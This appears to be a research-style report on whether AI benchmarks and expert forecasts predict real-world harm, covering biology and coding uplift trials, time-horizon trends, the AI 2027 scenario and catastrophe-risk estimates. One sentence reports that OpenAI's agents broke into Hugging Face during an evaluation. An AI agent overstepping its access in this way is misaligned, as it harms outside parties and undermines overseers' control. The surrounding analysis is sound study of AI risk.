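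Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that modelled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or teacher, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) managed it, compared with five without (6.6%). The leading models outperformed experts on benchmarks, which alone would have suggested a very different result. When planning the trial, the team assumed success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Specialists and superforecasters in a related study predicted 27% and 12%.

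However, AI may still have helped. People with AI did better at four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked across the tasks. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a small harmful effect and a substantial helpful one.

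The trial was also too small to reliably detect a moderate effect at such low success rates. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. By the standard formula, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. "No significant difference" is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect, though Active Site, which ran the trial, reasonably treats it as some evidence that the effect wasn't large in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

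Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the benchmark and laboratory results. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and can tell when an answer is wrong, while a novice may not know what to ask or when to doubt an answer. For example, models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and the AI group requested the correct materials no more often than the other group. The novices may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a picture. But those who used AI most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

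The benchmarks seem to have predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but their predictions of its size were far off. This supports the risk modellers, but only for novices using models from mid-2025. Better models could stop making mistakes about DNA even if their users stayed the same. A real attacker could also take longer than eight weeks or work with a group.

In an essay published by METR (2026), one of the people who helped run the trial explains that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The result also settled much of an old argument about how well novices do without AI. If a later trial finds that AI adds 15 percentage points, researchers will have a baseline to compare it with.

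### Programmers with and without AI

Programming should be an easier case for capability-based estimates, because the tests resemble the work. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, most of which they expected to take an hour or two. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. In METR's own tests, o3, one of the best models of that spring, completed tasks of about this length half the time. Developers and outside experts expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

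The capability tests may still have been right about what the models could do alone, but such tests don't measure the time people spend reading and correcting the AI's work. The developers knew their projects well and had to make that work fit existing code, so reading and correcting it may have taken more time than the AI saved.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI now cut task time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

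METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. As a hypothetical example, a developer might have nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. The whole list would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, but a trial of only the first nine tasks would find no benefit. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people from taking part.

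*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's view that the missing tasks were the ones where AI helped most, so the true effect was probably larger than the trial found.

METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task with an easily measured result, the kind of work on which AI has improved most.

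Speed is also different from value. A programmer may use AI to build a tool in a day that would otherwise have taken a week, even though nobody would have spent a week on it. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey in May. Likewise, a gang that writes ten times as many fraudulent emails won't steal ten times as much if most of the extra emails go to people who would never have replied.

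### Intent, materials, defences and adoption

Both kinds of trial measure uplift, which is closer to harm than a benchmark score but not enough to cause harm by itself. Somebody has to want to do damage, and most people with the ability never try. An attacker may also need materials or money. In the laboratory trial, the organisers provided all the equipment, so the 5.2% is not an estimate of how many novices could make a virus at home.

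Defences can change the outcome even when an attacker has everything else an attack needs. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides them into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. Suppose a criminal uses AI to imitate a company director's voice and order a payment. The company can avoid the fraud by never accepting payment orders by phone, defend against it by having a second employee confirm each order, or remedy it by getting the bank to reverse the transfer. A test of how convincing the voice sounds would give the same score whether the company took any of these measures or none.

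Some harms can't happen until organisations use AI widely, but adoption can also make a weak system dangerous. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It scored well but led to a bad result because it was less capable in use than in the test. Anyone who expected harm only from powerful AI would have overlooked this risk.

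### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how quickly AI affects society more than its capabilities will. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but patients won't benefit much sooner if clinical trials still take years. Faster trials would require changes to regulation and medical research, which a better model can't bring about by itself.

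They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If the chasm is real, benchmarks that consist mainly of checkable tasks will exaggerate AI's effects.

This argument is persuasive for harms that work through large organisations. A company can't replace its accountants with AI until it has reorganised its work, dealt with its legal duties and persuaded customers to accept the change. This takes time, and people can see it happening. A trend line for AI capability would therefore be a poor guide to when the company will replace them.

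The argument that slow adoption limits harm is much weaker for harms that need only a few users. A criminal gang doesn't have to consult a regulator or retrain a workforce before it tries a new model. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. If one in ten million of them wanted to cause a catastrophe (an invented figure), that would be 70 people, and slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not stop them. Harm can also occur without adoption by any outside organisation, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

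But even a small group has to overcome the other obstacles. In the laboratory trial, about 94% of participants failed even though they were willing and had the equipment and eight weeks. Cyberattacks have fewer obstacles of this kind because the attacker's tools are digital, a computer can often check whether a step has worked, and failed attempts may set the attacker back very little. At least until AI can direct laboratory equipment or people much more reliably, measured capability should therefore predict harm better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, although defenders can use the same models.

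Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. This partly addresses the objection about small groups, because a government that can't stop 70 people from using a model can still make their targets harder to damage. The remaining disagreement is about timing, because resilience also depends on institutions that change slowly, while a new model can reach attackers on the day of its release.

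### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could learn most by pairing benchmarks with uplift trials. They could randomly assign novices to use an older model, a newer one or only the internet, and repeat the trial as models improve. If the novices' success rate rose steadily with the benchmark score, the score would be a useful substitute for the trial. If the success rate stayed flat while scores doubled, developers would have to stop treating that benchmark as a sign of danger. If it jumped suddenly after a long flat stretch, that would support the view that one last obstacle had been stopping people, and researchers could look for a test of that obstacle.

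One trial can't reveal such a pattern, and trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it the following February, by which time developers had released better models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for a regular series of trials outside the commercial release cycle, ideally one every six months. It identifies a shortage of people who can run them well, rather than cost, as the main barrier. Trials also need common standards so that their results can be compared, and Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose 33 guidelines drawn from fields such as medicine, psychology and economics.

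Nobody can ethically run a trial of a complete attack, so evidence about the last part of the path from capability to harm has to come from records of real incidents. Security analyses by AI companies already indicate that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in cyberattacks, according to Bengio and colleagues. Testing whether capability predicts harm would require records of which model was used, which steps it carried out, and whether the attacker could have managed them without it. The records should also cover failed attacks. If AI appears in half of all successful attacks, that could mean it makes attackers much more dangerous, or only that half of all attackers now use it. If AI makes no difference, it should appear in about half of failed attacks too, provided that the attackers who use it are otherwise similar to those who don't.

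## How forecasts and scenarios of AI progress have fared

Predictions of harm are hard to check because few records of incidents exist, but many predictions of AI capabilities name a test, a score and a date, which makes them easier to check.

Several groups have checked forecasts of AI progress against events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* does this for a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* does the same for a survey that 421 people answered around the start of 2025. The Safety Report took its FrontierMath forecast from a standing panel of 339 experts, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update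 Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's answers from the spring of 2026. In March, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a forecast she had made only seven weeks earlier was too conservative.

The table sets some of the main predictions beside their outcomes.

| Made | Method | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Tournament | AI wins Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (specialists) | Gold-level score in July 2025 |
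| Around January 2025 | Survey median | FrontierMath: 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Around January 2025 | Survey median | Cybench (hacking tasks): 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% |
| Around January 2025 | Survey median | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: $16 billion by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| April 2025 | Scenario (*AI 2027*) | SWE-bench Verified (real software problems): 85% by the end of August 2025 | About 75% in August, 80.9% by the end of the year |
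| April 2025 | Curve published with *AI 2027* | 80% horizon: 4 hours at the end of 2025 | 1.5 hours in April 2026 |
| Summer 2025 | Expert panel median | FrontierMath: 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 88% by spring 2026 |
| January 2026 | Trend, adjusted upwards (Cotra) | 50% horizon: 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours in February; no reliable measurement above 16 hours in May |
| February 2026 | Trend (Safety Report) | 80% horizon: several hours by 2027, several days by 2030 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
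| April–May 2026 | Expert panel median | 80% horizon: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May |

Most of these forecasts were too low or look likely to be. Both of the predictions from *AI 2027* were too high.

### The FrontierMath forecast

FrontierMath has several tiers of difficulty, so the forecast and the outcome are comparable only if they cover the same tiers. Murphy and colleagues asked the experts about Tiers 1 to 3, leaving out Tier 4, whose problems can take an expert weeks or months. In Tiers 1 to 3, a quarter of the problems are near the level of a top undergraduate, half need a serious graduate background, and the last quarter need a specialist. Bengio and colleagues describe the forecast as being about "undergraduate-level" problems, which suggests an easier set than the one behind the UN panel's 88%, but that description fits only the first quarter.

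The United Nations panel also labels its figures Tiers 1–3, so the comparison is fair. One small difference is that the UN chart shows the best published score, while the Forecasting Research Institute can adjust the result if there is evidence that a model saw the problems in training.

When the experts answered, the best score so far was 19%. A median forecast should turn out too low about half the time, so a score above it is not in itself a mistake, but AI passed the experts' median for 2030 more than four years early. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, and AI nearly reached 90% in 2026. The public's median forecast, 50%, was further off.

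Respondents to the 2025 survey were almost exactly right about the same benchmark one year ahead, but the score then more than doubled in a few months. Benchmark scores often climb slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near the top, so a forecaster who sees a score of 19% and assumes steady yearly gains will tend to underestimate scores in later years.

The experts' forecast was also about half a year old when Bengio and colleagues published it for governments in February 2026. By then, the best score had already risen to 41%.

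### Hours by 2027, days by 2030

Bengio and colleagues also extended METR's trend at an 80% success rate. They started from a horizon of about 30 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. At that rate, the time needed to reach 3 hours 6 minutes (186 minutes) is

t = 7 × log₂(186/30) ≈ 18 months

Counting from December 2025, that would be June 2027. METR measured it in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, about a year earlier.

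Part of that lead may come from METR's change of tasks in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If the 80% horizon rose by the same proportion, the trend should have started at about 46 minutes and would have reached 186 minutes in February 2027, still nine months after the actual measurement.

It is less certain how long a task AI can handle. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The May figure could then be anywhere from 81 minutes to about seven hours. The same error would also shift the 30-minute starting point, so the evidence that the horizon grew faster than projected is stronger than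 the evidence that it is now three hours.

Bengio and colleagues made their projection conditional on the trend continuing at its current rate. The rate went up, so the projection wasn't wrong, but a ministry that planned around 2027 would still have been working to too late a date.

The second half of the projection, that AI would handle tasks lasting days by 2030, can't be checked yet. Eight hours, or one working day, is about 1.4 doublings beyond the May figure. AI would reach it in early 2027 on the seven-month trend, and in November 2026 on the UN panel's doubling time of 4.6 months. Yet the median expert in the spring survey gave AI a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Both groups expected much slower progress than even the long-run trend. Early evidence suggests they may have underestimated progress. The experts' median for the end of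 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR published a figure only 18 minutes short of that before the survey had closed.

Forecasts based on trend lines can also be too low. In January 2026, the long-run trend in the 50% horizon implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66, and solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. By March, Cotra expected the horizon to exceed 100 hours by December. That revised forecast is hard to check because METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons that long.

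### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament answered 172 questions, and 38 of them had known outcomes when the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the results. On AI, both groups expected too little. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
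| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes in the table are not independent, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to miss all of them. The table therefore shows something closer to one big mistake than to four. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' forecasts about 1 in 500, but these figures overstate how badly both groups did.

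The forecasters overestimated progress in some climate technologies, however. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

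Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. This result supports capability extrapolation only weakly. The simple rules did well partly because many questions asked about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly, and AI benchmark scores fit neither description.

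### AI 2027 against the calendar

Unlike most scenarios, *AI 2027* attached dates and numbers to its early steps, and critics began checking them within months. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, users commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong compared the scenario with the latest results. One pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had been about 64% when the scenario came out and was now 75%, but had to reach 85% by the end of the month to match the scenario. Another noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while a curve published with the scenario reached four hours by the end of the year.

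The critics were right about 2025. The SWE-bench score ended the year at 80.9%, below the figure forecast for August. The 80% time horizon was still under four hours in May 2026. At the UN panel's doubling time, it would have reached four hours around the end of June, six months later than forecast.

By November 2026, however, Mowshowitz put progress several months ahead of the scenario, citing METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. If he is right, *AI 2027* overestimated progress on two benchmarks but underestimated how quickly AI would speed up AI research, the development that drives its plot. The evidence for the underestimate is much weaker, because METR's estimate is very uncertain and outsiders can't easily check it, whereas anyone can look up a SWE-bench score. At the low end of METR's range, progress might not be ahead of the scenario.

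The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, also worked with Epoch AI and AI Digest, which ran the 2025 survey, to review its results. The respondents' views were similar to the project's. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The respondents forecast benchmarks fairly well, but those who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later, so the results give little support to either view.

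### Which scenarios fit the evidence so far

The OECD's four scenarios describe AI in 2030, so evidence up to December 2026 can rule one out only if AI capabilities have already exceeded those it describes.

"Progress Stalls" is already too low for software. It projects a 50% time horizon of four hours in mid-2030, but the entire confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was above four hours in February 2026. "Progress Slows" projects two days, or 16 working hours. METR added Mythos Preview and a warning about measurements above 16 hours on the same day in May, which suggests that AI was already near that level. "Progress Continues" projects 24 days, or 192 working hours. If Cotra's later guess of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026 is right, AI's time horizon will be over half that long by then.

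Progress in software and mathematics therefore fits "Progress Continues" or "Progress Accelerates". METR's assessment of Anthropic also fits, because the fastest scenario assumes that AI contributes more and more to its own development.

Results on work that is harder to check fit a slower scenario. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but thought, with uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. In the "Progress Accelerates" scenario, AI can do the job of a human remote worker. These results are well short of that, though the scenario's date is still more than three years away.

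Of the OECD's four main scenarios, "Progress Continues" fits the evidence best, but AI is ahead of it in software and behind it in judgement. The OECD's variants, in which some abilities advance further than others, are so far closer to what has happened than any of the four.

Of the UK's 2023 scenarios, which also describe 2030, "AI Disappoints" fits developments so far the least well. The UN panel reports that over a billion people use conversational AI every week, and AI agents already do much more than respond to requests, the low end of the scenarios' capability axis. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", at the high end, describes AI that acts without human input, improves itself and can set its own goals, but nobody has shown a system that does all of this.

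That leaves two scenarios in the middle. The evidence for "AI Disrupts the Workforce" is mixed. The UN panel cites a relative fall in employment of about 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, but almost no effect in Denmark. The misuse in AI "Wild West" is better documented, since criminals use AI in cyberattacks and AI-generated child sexual abuse material has become more common. A mixture of the two scenarios is the best match so far, and how much the first contributes depends on whether employment effects in other countries resemble those in the United States or Denmark.

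### Why a complete set of scenarios cannot fail

The OECD's four scenarios for 2030 range from no progress to AI that equals or surpasses people at most things, so one of them will look roughly right whatever happens. An outcome is evidence of foresight only if the forecaster considered it more likely than other people did. Finding a match among scenarios that cover every outcome is therefore unimpressive.

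A ministry testing its plans wants a set of scenarios that covers every outcome. But with such a set, the OECD can't later cite the scenario that came true as proof that the method works. The set as a whole can fail only if it leaves out an outcome, though an individual scenario can still be proved wrong if it includes numbers, as "Progress Stalls" has been for software.

Scenario writers can also redefine their capability scale between editions. In the UK's 2026 edition, the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than today's. That is sensible for planning, but a reader who sees only the new edition won't learn that AI had already passed the lowest level in the old one.

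Scenarios can be tested if forecasters give them probabilities. Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked experts which one the panel would say had happened. On average, the experts gave slow progress 28% and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate. A common scoring rule adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome, so a lower score is better. The experts will score 0.39 if the panel agrees in 2030 that progress was moderate, and 0.91 if it agrees that progress was rapid. Giving each scenario a third would score 0.67 either way, so the experts could do worse than someone who knew nothing.

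There are early signs that the 28% was too high. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can handle about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was past that level in February 2026 on METR's tasks, which are tidier than freelance jobs.

### What a good record shows

A forecaster with five correct answers about AI benchmarks has passed fewer than five tests, because models that improve on one benchmark usually improve on the others. If k results all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about

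k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent results. With five results and a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), that is 1.2. The five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are a case of this. Epoch AI notes that scores on two of them, FrontierMath and OSWorld (simple computer tasks), are closely related to scores on the other three. The respondents' good year is therefore not much more than one good guess about the general pace of progress. The same goes for the failures. Several groups were too low in a row, but they were all surprised by the same acceleration, and a forecaster who now adds a large correction could easily overshoot, as *AI 2027* did in 2025.

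Forecasters who are accurate about benchmarks are not reliably accurate about real-world outcomes. Those who were nearly right about FrontierMath expected AI companies to earn half the revenue they actually earned. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

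Epoch AI takes that last result as a sign that forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the level reflects a company's judgement about what its model can do and can change without anyone being harmed. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, specialists and superforecasters expected about five times as many of the people with AI to succeed as did. Forecasters have thus underestimated test scores but overestimated what beginners could do with the same generation of models, so raising every estimate to correct the first error would have made the second worse.

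Forecasts of catastrophes have almost no track record. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people more worried about human extinction were about as accurate on the 38 resolved questions as those less worried, with correlations close to zero. The test was crude because accuracy scores depended partly on questions about hydrogen and carbon capture.

More data will help only slowly. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another at 5%. A year without a catastrophe favours the first expert by a factor of 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05, so it would take about 60 such years for the evidence to favour that expert by 20 to 1. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including questions on AI milestones and the number of major public health emergencies.

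## Can experts give usable probabilities for AI catastrophes?

Forecasts of AI catastrophes won't have a useful track record for decades, so a government needs some other reason to trust them. One reason could be that well-informed people who first disagreed widely gave similar estimates after hearing each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether this would happen in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, where it put specialists and superforecasters into teams and rewarded them for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

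### How far apart the estimates are

Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from AI given by about 30 AI specialists and 88 superforecasters. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
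| Catastrophe, specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The specialists' median probability of extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. The specialists also disagreed with one another, with a quarter of them putting the probability at 12% or more and another quarter at 0.25% or less, a 48-fold difference.

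These specialists may not have been typical of their field. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cite figures for experts across all the tournament's subjects. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about extinction. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

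Forecasters disagree much less about smaller disasters. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median expert gave 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything on that scale could happen. Whether societies would react in time depends on their institutions, and AI specialists have no special expertise in those.

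The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. In a survey of the public linked to the tournament, people who answered in odds ("1 in …") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on specialists and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions. That is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would exceed the gap between the two groups' medians for 2100.

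It can be unclear what an expert's answer means. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported its expert panel's 23% for rapid AI progress by 2030 as a plain probability. It changed the wording after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the survey had asked respondents to predict what the panel would later say. An expert who was certain of moderate progress could also have answered 23% if they expected the panel to disagree about it.

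### How much argument and evidence changed minds

After four months of discussion, neither side in the tournament had materially changed the other's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their opinion when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

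Some participants gave more mundane reasons for the lack of movement. They had to argue in comment threads, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details by then. The lack of movement is therefore weaker evidence of an unbridgeable disagreement than it seems.

A follow-up project brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. The concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, though many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. The project also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might narrow the disagreement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the groups expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow a 20-point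 gap by about one point. They were much closer on whether AI would do severe harm to humanity at some time in the next thousand years, which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%.

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study also cited in the Safety Report, reports more success with a narrower question. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it had from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

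When both groups assumed that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the specialists' median rose only from 20% to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose from 8% to 18%. Such a result would therefore remove most of the disagreement between them. Many forecasters already expected high scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, so those scores would not have the same effect.

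But the groups still disagreed about how such an acceleration would affect the world. The study asked about four extreme outcomes, including a doubling of global energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each, and the specialists' was above 18%. Assuming that AI progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold, did not close the gap. Eighteen participants are too few to show how common these views are. Still, the study suggests that better capability tests could settle disputes about the pace of AI without doing much to resolve disputes about harm.

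### The sceptics' case

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not use numbers like these. They don't object to people making such forecasts or to companies using them. But they argue that a government must justify restricting what people can do, such as by banning the open release of AI models, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not enough by itself. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify the number.

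One way to estimate a probability is to count similar events, as a motor insurer does with accidents. Statisticians call these events a reference class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

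A forecaster can also rely on a well-tested theory. Nobody has observed an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these how often large ones occur. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an asteroid would have to be for its dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI. Some assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a brain, but that assumption is much less well supported than the asteroid physics and has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

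That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show who is good at estimating tiny probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the cautious forecaster is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point.

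A common way to score forecasts is to take the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If ε is the lowest answer the cautious forecaster will give, the average difference between the two scores is proportional to ε², while chance makes an average over N questions vary by about √(0.1/N). For the difference to stand out, N must be on the order of

1/ε⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100 million

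Scoring by squared errors would take about a trillion questions.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may get an easier set. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. Researchers could therefore detect a habit of exaggerating small risks in a field with many such risks to forecast. But no one can find 1,000 events that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the lack of a reference class is the more serious problem.

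Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also gives forecasters a reason to avoid very low estimates, because anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI. That is a reasonable rule for a debate about restrictions, but it means the essay can't show that the risk is low.

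Finally, they worry about how governments would use the numbers. If a catastrophe would kill billions of people, even a 1% chance seems to justify almost anything, including a halt to AI development. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however small the chance that God exists. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

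They do see a role for forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record. Narayanan also contributed to the paper by Murphy and colleagues on the expert panel, which makes such forecasts.

### Why governments may need probabilities anyway

A government that refuses to name a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose a safety measure costs C a year and would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe by a fraction r, and the catastrophe would do damage L. The measure is worth its cost if the yearly probability p satisfies

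p > C / (r × L)

In an invented example, a measure costs $100 billion a year and cuts the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by a tenth. The government values the loss from that catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, or about $1.2 million a life. The measure breaks even if the catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. If the government rejects the measure on these figures, it is treating the probability as lower than that, even if it has never discussed a number.

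The specialists' median of 12% is about 0.16% a year if spread evenly over the years to 2100, and the superforecasters' 2.13% is about 0.03%. The specialists' median would justify the measure, but the superforecasters' would not. If the measure cost $10 billion, the break-even probability would fall to 0.01%, and both medians would justify it. The estimates can therefore be useful for some choices even when the groups disagree widely.

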